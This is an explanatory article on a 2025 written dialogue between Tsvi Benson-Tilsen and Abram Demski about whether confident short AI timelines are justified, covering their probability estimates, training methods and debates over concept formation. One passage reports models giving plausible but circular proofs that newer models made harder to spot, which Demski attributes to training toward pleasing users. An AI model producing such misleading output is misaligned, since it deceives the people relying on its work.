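# "Do confident short timelines make sense?": the dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski

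## Who argued what, and what were they forecasting?

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level, usually given as the probability that it will do so by a certain date. They matter a lot to people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad), because the date determines which kinds of preparation can be finished in time. By 2025 some of those people thought it more likely than not that AI would outdo humans at nearly everything within about five years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue published on 15 July 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debate whether the evidence supports that much confidence. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Demski defended short timelines, while Benson-Tilsen argued against them, mainly because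 he thinks general intelligence needs several ideas that nobody has had yet.

Both men have theoretical backgrounds. Benson-Tilsen trained in mathematics and logic, and in June 2017 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years there he decided neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. Demski is an independent researcher in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it can reason with limited computing power. MATS's profile *Abram Demski* lists *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant, as his best-known work; lately he has been modelling when people can justifiably trust AI.

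Benson-Tilsen and Demski had argued about timelines before, most recently on a video call with a few other people. Benson-Tilsen botched the recording, so the beginning and the last third are missing. He still couldn't see how Demski, or anyone, had become so confident in short timelines, so the two started again in writing. Over several weeks they wrote long messages, quoting and answering each other piece by piece, sometimes before finishing the other's message. Both complained at the end that the threading had made the discussion messy. A long comment thread followed, which contains some of the most useful numbers.

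Demski says he took part because his estimate depends on whom he last talked to. After time with Benson-Tilsen or the researcher Sam Eisenstat, his median date for superintelligence is decades away. After time with Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau, it is a single-digit number of years away. Benson-Tilsen had told him to "argue or update", and Demski wanted to find out whether his current view would hold up. Two things had pushed that view towards shorter timelines. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 persuaded him that the big AI companies can change methods when an old one stops working. The second was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems good at programming take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, meaning progress that feeds on itself. In that scenario, AI can lag behind people at many things and still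 reach that point, so long as it keeps improving at the skills that research needs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their own dates in both directions.

### How developers train the systems in question

The dialogue is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text on a huge amount of human writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains a second network to predict their ratings, then uses its scores to train the language model to give answers that people would rate highly. ChatGPT introduced the public to this combination in November 2022.

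The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR (Demski writes RLVF, with an F for "feedback"). Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check without a human rater, let it write out a long chain of reasoning, and strengthen whatever reasoning ended in a correct answer. This method produced the "reasoning models" that began with o1. It directly trains the model only on tasks that a program can grade, but Demski expects some of the improvement to carry over to other tasks.

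### What would count as arrival

Benson-Tilsen had defined what he was forecasting, artificial general intelligence (AGI), two years earlier in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He means something that changes the world on a vast scale the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out, figuring out a great deal, and using the results to build powerful artifacts. He adds that a narrow program that only searched arrangements of atoms until it found a way to do atomically precise manufacturing could also threaten everyone, but he wouldn't call it AGI.

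Demski uses "AGI" for systems that already exist. He takes "general" to contrast with narrow AI, such as chess engines or X-ray classifiers, and sees an extremely large gap in generality between LLMs and everything else people have built. He reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for "the really dangerous thing that can do almost anything better than humans can". Benson-Tilsen called it "very very stupid" to use "AGI" for current systems, since half of what they were arguing about was whether those systems are generally intelligent at all. He proposed "LP25" instead, short for "learning programs in 2025". Demski accepted LP25 and agreed to avoid "AGI" for the disputed future system, which he continued to call ASI.

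The two are forecasting roughly the same thing. When Demski answered Benson-Tilsen's main argument, he replaced "general intelligence" with "ASI" throughout, and warned that the translation was "not totally safe". Benson-Tilsen's later wording comes close to Demski's. In the discussion under *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025), he glosses AGI as intelligence beyond the human in every way, including scientific and technological creativity. Their definitions differ on what counts as progress before it arrives. Demski's is about performance, so each new task an AI masters looks like progress. Benson-Tilsen's is about the route, and a system could master a great many tasks without having started on it.

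### The numbers

The dialogue and the 2023 essay contain at least nine separate figures, and they don't all describe the same event.

| Whose forecast | Probability | Of what | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski | about 50% | "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence" by 2029 | Benson-Tilsen's opening, reporting Demski's view |
| Demski | 60% | AGI by 2030 | Benson-Tilsen's replies |
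| Demski | no more than 10% | ASI by July 2030, if the only change is bigger training runs | Demski, late in the exchange |
| Demski | "something like 30%" | an intelligence explosion before 2030 | Demski's reconsidered view |
| Demski | 30% | strongly superhuman AI within "a few more years", after two more years of steady progress | Demski's closing thoughts |
| Benson-Tilsen | 3–10% | AGI within 10 to 15 years or so | 2023 essay |
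| Benson-Tilsen | 40–45% | AGI in the 45 or so years after that | 2023 essay |
| Benson-Tilsen | under 4% | the AI companies' current kind of work leads to AGI by 2030 | Benson-Tilsen's first long reply |
| Benson-Tilsen | 0.5–1% | AGI by the end of 2030 | comments, July 2025 |

Demski's 50% and 60% could be two points on one curve, with 50% by 2029 and 60% by 2030, and in the comments he lists 60%, 50% and 30% as numbers he had stated. He came down to 30% after concluding that an intelligence explosion before 2030 needs either one or two more big advances in training or success from scale alone. But he measured that drop from 50% and doesn't say what happened to the 60%. The event had also changed from superintelligence to an intelligence explosion, which could begin in late 2029 without producing superintelligence by 2030. The 30% in his closing thoughts is a different forecast again, with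 a later deadline and a condition. It assumes two more years of progress at the current rate, after which programming with AI "mostly just works", and then gives people a few more years to finish the job.

Benson-Tilsen's "under 4%" is a ceiling on one route to AGI, so it is compatible with his overall figure of 0.5% to 1%, but a reader who took 4% as his overall estimate would overstate it by a factor of four or more. He says he has repeatedly stated the lower figures and cites the 2023 essay as an example, but they don't appear there. The essay gives 3% to 10% over 10 to 15 years and a median around 2075, all of which he labels "butt-numbers". If the 3% to 10% were spread evenly over that period, the probability of AGI before the end of 2030 would be somewhere between 1.5% and 7.5%.

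Benson-Tilsen suggests a way to bring the two sets of numbers closer together. He says he would start a proper model from a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes the wait until a given number of random events have happened one after another. If AGI requires, say, five insights in sequence, very little of the probability falls in the first few years, because five insights rarely arrive that fast. Such a distribution could well put only 1% before 2031. But he never does the calculation or reconciles the numbers.

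Demski's lowest probability for an intelligence explosion before 2030 is still more than seven times the highest probability Benson-Tilsen gives to the companies' current work producing one by then.

### How sure is "confident"?

The participants meant different things by "confident" in the title, which became clear only in the comment thread. Demski said he remembered, from an unrecorded conversation, that Benson-Tilsen would count anything above 1% by the end of 2030 as high confidence. Benson-Tilsen was astonished, and Demski withdrew the claim. Asked where he would draw the line, Benson-Tilsen said he would disagree with someone at 10% but struggle to find anything to discuss on that basis alone. At around 25%, he would expect the two of them to find the disagreement by comparing reasons. In the dialogue itself, he had said that 15% wouldn't strike him as especially anomalous, but that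 a number above 50% baffled him.

Cole Wyeth, a commenter who also thinks 60% by 2030 is too high, reserves "high confidence" for 75% and above. Demski pointed out that none of his numbers met this standard, and asked whether Wyeth was really arguing against him. Wyeth answered that he was, and suggested "high credence" as a better phrase for numbers like Demski's. He said you wouldn't call yourself highly confident of winning a lottery even if you knew your ticket was one of only three that could win.

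Odds show better than probabilities how far apart people are. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 30% is 3 to 7. To join Demski at 30%, somebody at 1% would therefore need evidence about 42 times more likely if superintelligence is coming by 2030 than if it isn't. Moving from 1% to 10% takes a factor of 11, and moving from 10% to 30% takes less than 4. So most of the distance is between 1% and 10%, where Benson-Tilsen expects little to talk about, which is a bit odd. He seems to be bothered by 25% partly because of what people would do if they believed it. He says that a number like that has bad strategic implications, then reconsiders and says that 10% probably does too.

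### What the dates decide

Benson-Tilsen and Demski both want AGI research to stop, despite disagreeing about when AGI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen thinks that even a 0.09% chance of killing everyone would make the companies' work an atrocity, and he wants an immediate ban. Demski ends his closing thoughts with a call to shut down all AGI research. Because the research hasn't stopped, the timeline still affects what else people should work on, which is Benson-Tilsen's stated reason for having the argument. He thinks that people trying to reduce existential risk put far too much into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years and too little into plans that need longer.

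The 2023 essay gives the reasoning. Suppose everyone correctly believes that AGI will probably come soon. Each funder and researcher picks something near the top of the same list of priorities, and nobody checks what the whole community's choices add up to. Projects that would help within a decade fill the top of the list, while a project that would help in 30 years gets no money, even if it deserved a small share. The shortage then perpetuates itself, because people don't propose slow projects when they expect no funding, and funders see no good slow projects to fund.

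This argument doesn't depend on Benson-Tilsen's low probabilities. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 still leaves 40% for later dates, and the mechanism he describes would still cause people to neglect those dates. His numbers affect how large the correction should be. He also has a practical stake in the argument, since he now works on the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology to let parents make genetic choices for their future children, partly in the hope that smarter people could handle AI better. When asked whether the disease-prevention case for the project assumes no AGI within two decades, he said it assumes "not being very confident" that AGI will arrive by then. But he held his view before the project, as human intelligence enhancement was already one of his two favoured interventions in 2023.

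The usual reply is that short timelines deserve more effort than their probability suggests. One LessWrong user, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, reasoned that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, so each person's contribution counts for more. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Delaney's *What timelines to act on* credits to Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, uses "leverage" to mean the impact you can expect from a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be true. The note gives a second reason to prioritise short timelines, which is that the danger of AI seizing control is greater when it arrives quickly.

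If we treat everything after 2030 as one case and let *p* be the probability of superintelligence by then, another hour of work aimed at the early case is worth more than one aimed at the later case when its leverage is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as high. At Demski's 30% that ratio is 2.3, and work on the early case might have that much more leverage just because it is neglected. The ratio rises to 9 at 10% and to 99 at Benson-Tilsen's 1%, where the argument from leverage looks hopeless.

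Forethought doubts that the advantage is so one-sided in any case. More time lets a movement grow, and the note puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year; eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. More time also brings better understanding of the problem. The note's rough estimates favour timelines of two to ten years for work against an AI takeover, with researchers who can start now better placed at the short end and funders at the long end. For improving the future in other ways, given that no takeover happens, they favour ten years or more. (The clock here runs to full automation of AI research, an earlier milestone than superintelligence.)

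Benson-Tilsen would reject the reply because neglect makes an hour's work more valuable only if the work has some chance of succeeding. In his essay, he writes that if AGI comes in five years everyone dies, because nobody will have learned to control it by then. On that view, most people can do almost nothing to change the outcome if AGI comes that soon, however few others are working on it.

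## Does past progress show that few ideas are missing?

Demski began by arguing that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around human level. He compared language models to students at different stages of schooling. OpenAI's GPT-1 (June 2018) wrote at about elementary-school level, GPT-2 (February 2019) at middle-school level, GPT-3 (June 2020) at high-school level, and GPT-4 (March 2023) at undergraduate level in every subject at once. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) was roughly at graduate-student level. He reasoned that if the pace held, AI would soon pass the best humans in every field. Demski called this argument naive, and noted that GPT-4 did very well on the maths SAT, a US college admissions test, while still making elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

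Benson-Tilsen answered that it wouldn't be a coincidence if models stopped near human level. People produced most of the data that models learn from, so a model might well get about as good as people and then stall. Demski conceded that this "invalidates Argument 1, at least as written". It's also hard to infer a rate of progress from Demski's list, because the four steps took 8, 16, 33 and 12 months, and school grades end at about the level where the forecast matters most.

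Demski didn't quite give up on it, though. He later brought in a graph with similar labels and said he expected AI in 2027 to resemble a smart PhD student about as well as GPT-4 had resembled a smart high-schooler. Benson-Tilsen called the comparison "utterly wrong" because it holds on some dimensions and fails on others that matter more. Demski agreed that it failed on some important dimensions, but they never worked out how important those were.

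### What each kind of training can reach

Demski's repaired argument starts from the two changes of method described earlier, RLHF in 2022 and RLVR in 2024. He thinks each one raised the limit on what a model could learn:

- A model that only predicts text can at best do what humans can produce a lot of data for.
- With RLHF, the limit moves up to what humans can judge, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In practice it's lower, because the network that predicts ratings only partly learns human judgement, and raters often work in a hurry.
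- With RLVR, the limit is what we can test, and we can test performance far above the human level.

Demski had described talking to a model about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and finding that it performed badly when he raised new ideas. Benson-Tilsen asked whether that counted as a "test", and Demski said it did, since people could build a benchmark for it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that benchmarks favour short, similar tasks with an obvious right answer, and that AI training has the same bias. Evolution selected whatever made an organism successful, whether the mental operation involved took half a second or five years, whereas AI developers mostly optimise for single tasks that end quickly. Demski agreed, and accepted that this should produce AI with lopsided abilities. Demski therefore has a good case that RLVR can exceed human performance where answers are easy to check,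 but a much weaker case elsewhere.

He also looked for a limit beyond RLVR. TJ, who had attended the video call, suggested that language models could approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from things people already know. A model that has memorised most of what humans have written could chain those facts together, then build on the results. Demski proposed a higher limit, the "inductive closure", after a study in which models worked out rules that their training examples only implied. A model would reach this limit by deducing everything it can, adding whatever it can infer by generalising, and repeating both steps.

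A commenter objected that this was far too powerful. The deductive closure of the axioms of set theory alone would contain all provable mathematics, including an answer to any open conjecture that has a proof or disproof. We already have an algorithm for finding all of it, which is to try every possible proof in turn, but it takes impossibly long. Demski agreed and said he should have put computational bounds on the closure.

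That correction weakens his argument more than he admits. The unbounded closure depends only on what humans know, but what a system can reach on a realistic budget also depends on how well it searches. There are far too many chains of inference to try them all, so the system needs a way to pick the promising ones, and that may be just what the missing ideas would provide.

In 2025, when Demski asked a model to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible proof that assumed what it was supposed to show, and newer models only made the error harder to spot. He suspected that training had pushed them too far toward giving people what they asked for, and that better training could fix this. Later results in mathematics support his view. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks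 (quoted in Willison 2026). By August, OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. But the ten proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so they aren't just proofs with errors that are harder to spot.

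### The argument from missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen's own case doesn't rest on any particular limit. He set it out in the dialogue as a numbered argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, by which he means basic insights into how to build a mind.
2. Computer hardware doesn't embody those ideas by default, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges. So before we look at the evidence, general intelligence is probably a long way off, because people can't come up with many such ideas in a couple of years.
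3. There isn't strong evidence that we have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore take a fairly uninformed stance, leaning somewhat towards earlier dates.
5. An uninformed stance spreads the probability over a long period, which means long timelines.

Demski agrees with the first step but expects the ideas to be easier to find. He objected to the second step because the same reasoning would seem to show that bridges are a long way off. A commenter replied that bridges were a long way off for most of the time when none existed. Demski answered that simple bridges are easy and useful, so they were never far off once humans existed.

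Demski had a serious point about where a forecaster starts. If all you know is that steel doesn't assemble itself, nearly everything in the modern world looks very improbable. Before you ask about superintelligence, you have to take account of intelligent life, an industrial revolution and several decades of computing. Someone who skips this and counts only evidence that is obviously about superintelligence can leave out Demski's reasons without answering them. He admits that he can't prove the fault lies in the second step and not the third, since there's no objective line between what you assume at the start and what you count as evidence.

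Benson-Tilsen then amended the analogy to say that even a mind with understanding and agency can't build a bridge from beams unless it understands loads, steel and so on. He hadn't meant that bridges must assemble themselves. Demski replied that people who have already collected the beams can probably build the bridge, though he granted that they'd have trouble if nobody had invented trigonometry. He compared his picture of superintelligence arriving soon to an architect who throws so many beams into the river that the pile rises above the water and you can drive across. Benson-Tilsen said the pile would collapse under the first truck.

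The amended analogy is better, but it's no longer about where to start. Whether today's builders know enough is a question of evidence, so the argument now depends mostly on the third step.

AI's progress so far is an obvious source of evidence, and Demski asked why Benson-Tilsen excluded it. Benson-Tilsen judges by the history of great ideas, which most people never have and a lucky person has once in a lifetime. Demski thinks other kinds of intellectual work are a better comparison. He says you can often sit down with an ordinary algorithm and make it 10 or 100 times faster by finding several small improvements, and that AI researchers can quickly test whether an idea works.

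Benson-Tilsen had partly answered this in the 2023 essay, where he discusses an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. The computing power devoted to AI, Shulman says, has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. We're therefore moving unusually quickly through the range of amounts that AI might require, so the chance of AI in any given year is high. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if every necessary input is growing like that. He thinks the supply of great original thinking about intelligence isn't, partly because many of the new researchers work on scaling up or varying existing ideas. That's a reason to discount past progress, but hardly a reason to ignore it, because he doesn't show that the missing ideas require such thinking.

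### What an uninformed stance implies

Even if you accept the first four steps, the fifth doesn't give you a specific probability. If you spread the probability evenly over the next century, the first five years get 5%. If you spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years, so that the period from 1 to 10 years gets as much as the period from 10 to 100, the first five years get about 35%. Both are reasonable choices if you have no other information. Demski's revised 30% falls between them, while Benson-Tilsen's 0.5% to 1% is well below both, so he must be basing his estimate on something he thinks he knows.

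Presumably that's his belief that several ideas are missing and arrive slowly. The Erlang distributions he suggested in 2023 show how much this belief can affect a timeline estimate. The table below is only an illustration, and it assumes that ideas arrive at random at a steady average rate, that each has to wait for the one before, and that putting them to use takes no time.

| Ideas missing | Chance of having them all within 5 years, at one idea per 50 years | At one per 10 years | At one per 5 years |
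|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Two | 0.5% | 9% | 26% |
| Three | 0.02% | 1.4% | 8% |

With three ideas missing and one arriving per decade on average, the chance is 1.4%, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's forecast. Doubling the pace makes the chance more than five times as high. If the ideas didn't have to come in sequence and researchers could look for all three at once, with an average wait of ten years for each, the chance would be 6%.

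Benson-Tilsen says in the 2023 essay that he doesn't know how many insights are needed, so he would have to average over the rows, and the top row matters most. At one idea per decade, a 2.5% chance that only one is missing already contributes a full percentage point. He also claims, "though not super strongly", that humanity doesn't yet have enough ideas. With that much doubt, he can only get down to 1% if new ideas are extremely rare or take years to put to use. He may believe both, but he hasn't argued for either in enough detail to support a number that low.

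Scott Alexander gets a similar figure for one missing idea in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the median wait for the next breakthrough equals the time since the last one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, the chance is 25% within about five years. But Alexander is estimating when another idea of that size will arrive. That idea might not be the missing one, and others might still be needed after it.

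### The missing update, the dam and the horses

Demski replied to the third step that he can talk to his computer as he would to a human, and asked whether both of them would once have called that strong evidence. Benson-Tilsen answered that when a language model does something impressive, we rightly conclude that it's more generally intelligent than we expected, but we should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we thought. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update". For example, if a person talks fluently about category theory, you can infer that they'd recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting, but he thinks that inference fails for language models.

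Demski agrees with a version of this. In 2016 he privately gave even odds that deep learning could be the right approach, and he expected AI built that way to handle language first. He was still surprised when it happened, because he had assumed that such fluent conversation would come with more "actual understanding". On his shorter timeline, that understanding comes later, much as cars and aeroplanes improved after poor early versions. He also drew a different lesson from the surprise, which is that a lot of progress in AI comes from scaling up and doesn't require once-in-a-century insights.

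The missing update is valid, but it only weakens the evidence from each new success. It doesn't make success evidence against general intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't use it that way, since he says that today's models should shorten people's timelines somewhat. If people applied the update after the fact to whatever AI does next, no achievement would ever count for much. Benson-Tilsen partly avoids this problem by naming achievements that would change his mind, such as AI producing mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting.

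Demski compares their disagreement to two people watching water rise behind a dam. The water has risen exponentially, from less than an inch to several feet. He worries that it will soon overflow, while Benson-Tilsen insists that the dam is very high. Benson-Tilsen replies that there is another dam upstream, which somebody opened a little, then a lot, and has now opened completely. The water from upstream stands for human data and explains the recent rise, so you can't simply extend the curve, though other rivers with dams of their own may feed the same lake. Demski doubts that the water has finished arriving, and thinks it could burst another dam by speeding up AI research.

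In Benson-Tilsen's own analogy, the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, and somebody concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but people had to invent several other technologies first. Demski broadly accepted this but denied that the choice of method matters so much in AI. He said that genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection, do about as well as deep learning given similar ingenuity and computing power. He offered no evidence for this surprising claim.

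He could have given a better reply. Vehicles keep improving in the carriage story, and Benson-Tilsen expects the same of AI because people switch to new ideas when the old ones run out. In a corresponding argument about dates, Astral Codex Ten says companies will look for a new approach when the current one stops working, and can immediately give it huge amounts of computing power. The carriage analogy doesn't show how long the switch would take. If it takes months, a forecast based on the trend could be right about the date even though it's wrong about the method, but if it takes decades, the trend is a poor guide.

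### Fixing one gap at a time

Mateusz Bagiński, who was also on the video call, compared the debate to whack-a-mole, the arcade game in which you hit one mole and another pops up. People who worry about AI often use this comparison against optimists. Even if you have an answer to every danger I've named, they say, one that nobody has thought of will kill you, so you need a solution that covers them all. Bagiński argued that Demski should likewise expect language models to have shortcomings nobody has described yet, however many he can imagine fixing. To be confident of superintelligence soon, Demski would need a systematic understanding of intelligence.

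Demski replied that in AI safety the first mole you miss can end the game, but people trying to make AI more capable have "infinite retries" and can learn from their failures. He added that they don't need to hit every mole, only the ones in the way of AI that speeds up AI research.

Bagiński replied in the comments that all the moles may have a common cause, which he called a "latent generator". If they do, patching symptoms probably won't remove it, unless the patches happen to add up to a solution. He agreed that unlimited time and resources would eventually be enough, but the claim under discussion was a 60% chance by 2030. This is a good answer, because retries make success more likely without making it quick. Demski suggested that researchers could study the small moles, notice the pattern and find the source, getting stronger with each hit as the AI improves. Bagiński found this somewhat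 compelling but thought it rather unlikely to work.

A commenter called Noosphere89 thought the common cause was already known, arguing that language models mainly lack long-term memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the model can't develop a small insight into a larger one over months. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept getting stuck in loops because it had no lasting memory.

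Benson-Tilsen calls this sort of argument "We just need X", and he had a standard reply to it. His list of Xs in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* already included memory and continual learning. He replies that failing to see what would stop something from working doesn't mean it will work. He also argues that having some version of X doesn't give you the full power of X. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, but he thinks children's play and the competition between organisms in evolution contain far more structure than that. Similarly, a model that updates its weights every night might still learn very differently from a person.

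Prominent people in the industry have disagreed about how hard continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that wouldn't go away within a few years, and that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Such a solution wouldn't answer Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that continual learning is the last gap. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, comes closer to Bagiński's view. He takes up the argument that companies wouldn't need to prepare so many careful demonstrations and practice environments if their models had the core of human learning. Robotics is his best example. People quickly learn to operate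 today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough, yet developers still have to collect data from a thousand different homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

### How "A Bear Case" has fared

Before his final reply, Demski read *A Bear Case* by Thane Ruthenis (2025), who shares Benson-Tilsen's doubts about language models but expects a much shorter wait for AGI. Ruthenis wrote that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI, but he thought that few insights were still missing and guessed that somebody would find them in 5 to 15 years. In the comments, he put his confidence in the overall picture at about 80%. His position shows that you can deny that current methods are enough and still be worried about the 2030s.

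His predictions about software have done badly. He wrote that AI agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, and that current methods wouldn't fix this. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can now often complete enormous programming jobs if the results are easy to check and the work needs little original thinking. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January 2026 forecast for the length of software task AI could complete half the time already looked too low by early March.

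Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning wouldn't generalise much beyond work that is easy to verify, and this has held up better. Programming and mathematical proof are the most favourable cases for RLVR, so successes there don't refute him. But he was too dismissive about discovery, expecting reports of AI innovating on its own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. People chose the ten problems that Astra solved, but they didn't supply the proofs, which a computer can check.

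He doubted that longer chains of reasoning would lead to AI "solving" mathematics, but wrote that if they did, he couldn't estimate the consequences and the rest of his predictions might be wrong. AI hasn't solved mathematics as a whole, but Planned Obsolescence describes it proving dozens of obscure theorems in the middle of 2026. That is close enough to the case he described that his figure of 5 to 15 years now deserves much less weight.

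## Can language models form new concepts, or only reuse learned ones?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the ability to form concepts is what matters, and a system could prove many theorems without forming any concepts of its own. He calls an idea "originary" if it arose in the mind that has it, and non-originary if that mind got it some other way, such as by copying. For example, he thinks children mostly form the concept of a chair on their own and then attach the word "chair" to it. A language model gets both the concept and the word from text written by people who already had them.

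An idea can be originary for the person who has it even if others had it thousands of years ago, though a novel idea has to be originary for whoever has it first. One commenter pointed out that very few humans ever advance the frontier of a field, and that you might have to raise a billion people to get one who noticeably advances a particular field. Benson-Tilsen replied that practically all children have the ability he means. Their ideas are rarely new to the world because other people have already made the easy discoveries, but he thinks the mechanism is roughly the same as the one behind new discoveries.

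This makes the ability hard to test for in a language model, because a model that produces an old idea may have either worked it out or absorbed it from its training data. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price spent December 2025 giving a chatbot open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They announced that it had solved one, but a few hours later somebody found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. The model's solution could still have been originary, but nobody could show that it was. So the argument keeps coming back to novel results, even though novelty isn't quite what Benson-Tilsen is asking about.

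### Why text and training might not teach it

Benson-Tilsen's first reason for doubt is that people don't publish how they think. Mathematicians leave their failed ideas out of published proofs. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how discovery works, but he thinks a proper account would take centuries, because people can't observe most of what their minds do. A model is therefore trained on the results, without the thinking that led to them. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he describes what it learns as "fixed, partial concepts". A model can combine these concepts and draw conclusions from them, but it can't rework them to fit a new context, so it stops recognising new analogies well before a human would.

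His second reason is that AI training is biased towards short tasks with clear answers, while evolution wasn't. Evolution could even favour a genetic change that took 20 years to build up into a more capable mind. AI researchers' decisions have a similar bias, since they test ideas in small training runs and mainly learn about problems that appear there. Benson-Tilsen grants that quick feedback is a huge advantage, and he expects people to create general intelligence about a million times faster than evolution did. He also expects them to find mostly the easy improvements along the way.

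Demski agrees that you can't reconstruct an author's mind from their writing. But he expects near-term models to be able to represent the important mechanisms, and near-term training data to contain enough traces of them for training to pick them out. He marked this as a probable "double crux", meaning that either man would change his broader view if he changed his mind about this point.

The argument from published text is strongest against models that only learn to predict text. Under RLVR, a model produces its own false starts and gets feedback on where they led. Demski expects that a model trained this way to prove theorems will eventually have to invent abstractions mid-problem to keep improving. AI companies have also started paying for some of the thinking that published text leaves out. Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have been paying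 mathematicians for the past two years, and that mathematicians' thoughts as they work through a problem are among the most valuable data an AI can learn from. Benson-Tilsen could reply that introspection doesn't go deep enough to help, but he would then need to show that models need to learn the thinking it misses.

### Creativity by degrees

Demski thinks current models are "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative". He took Benson-Tilsen to be saying that they have no fluid intelligence (the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, as opposed to recalling stored knowledge). Benson-Tilsen corrected him, saying that a trained model has a tiny but nonzero amount, probably of an odd shape. So they disagree about how much fluid intelligence models have and how fast it will grow.

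In his closing thoughts, Demski breaks creativity into parts. He says that models can combine concepts they've learned in useful new ways "to some limited extent", and he expects significant improvement just from making them bigger. He is less sure that they can form new concepts while finding their way around an unfamiliar subject, and says that perhaps they basically can't. He expects most of the improvement there to come from deliberate innovation. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because forming new concepts in this way is close to what Benson-Tilsen has been talking about throughout the dialogue.

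Demski also worries about what he calls "god-of-the-gaps" arguing. In theology, the phrase describes crediting God with whatever science hasn't explained yet, so that God's role shrinks with every discovery. Demski fears that people will keep redefining "creative" to mean whatever AI can't do yet, which is easy because most innovations look obvious afterwards. He points out that the word can also be defined too broadly. If human knowledge is only what people have written down, a calculator counts as creative whenever it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

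The best defence against this charge is to say in advance what would count. Benson-Tilsen did so in an earlier comment, which he repeated in the dialogue. He predicted that in the next few years LLMs probably wouldn't:

1. come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as the ones humans come up with;
2. do insightful science on their own;
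3. perform as well as current LLMs after training on 300 times less data.

He sets a high bar for forming new concepts. He said he could write a short program that prints definitions by pairing properties from a list, and that some would probably be new and useful, but this wouldn't impress him much. But he said it would be "pretty crazy" for an LLM to invent something like a standard definition of curvature before any human did.

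### Two studies about learning

Demski's main evidence that language models have a little creativity is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained models on scattered facts, then tested them on something the facts implied but never stated. In one experiment, the training text gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, and the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris. In another, the model was trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and could sometimes write the code for it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

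Demski thinks this shows models learning new concepts by induction. Benson-Tilsen says they only attached a label to a concept they already had, which is the last step in the child's case and "not the important part". He suspected that Demski had skimmed the paper and believed too much of it, but Demski had talked to the author instead of reading it. Benson-Tilsen is clearly right about Paris, which the model had learned about before the experiment. The function is a harder case, because a model might build one it has never seen out of operations it has learned. Even so, that's much closer to combining concepts than to inventing the idea of a function.

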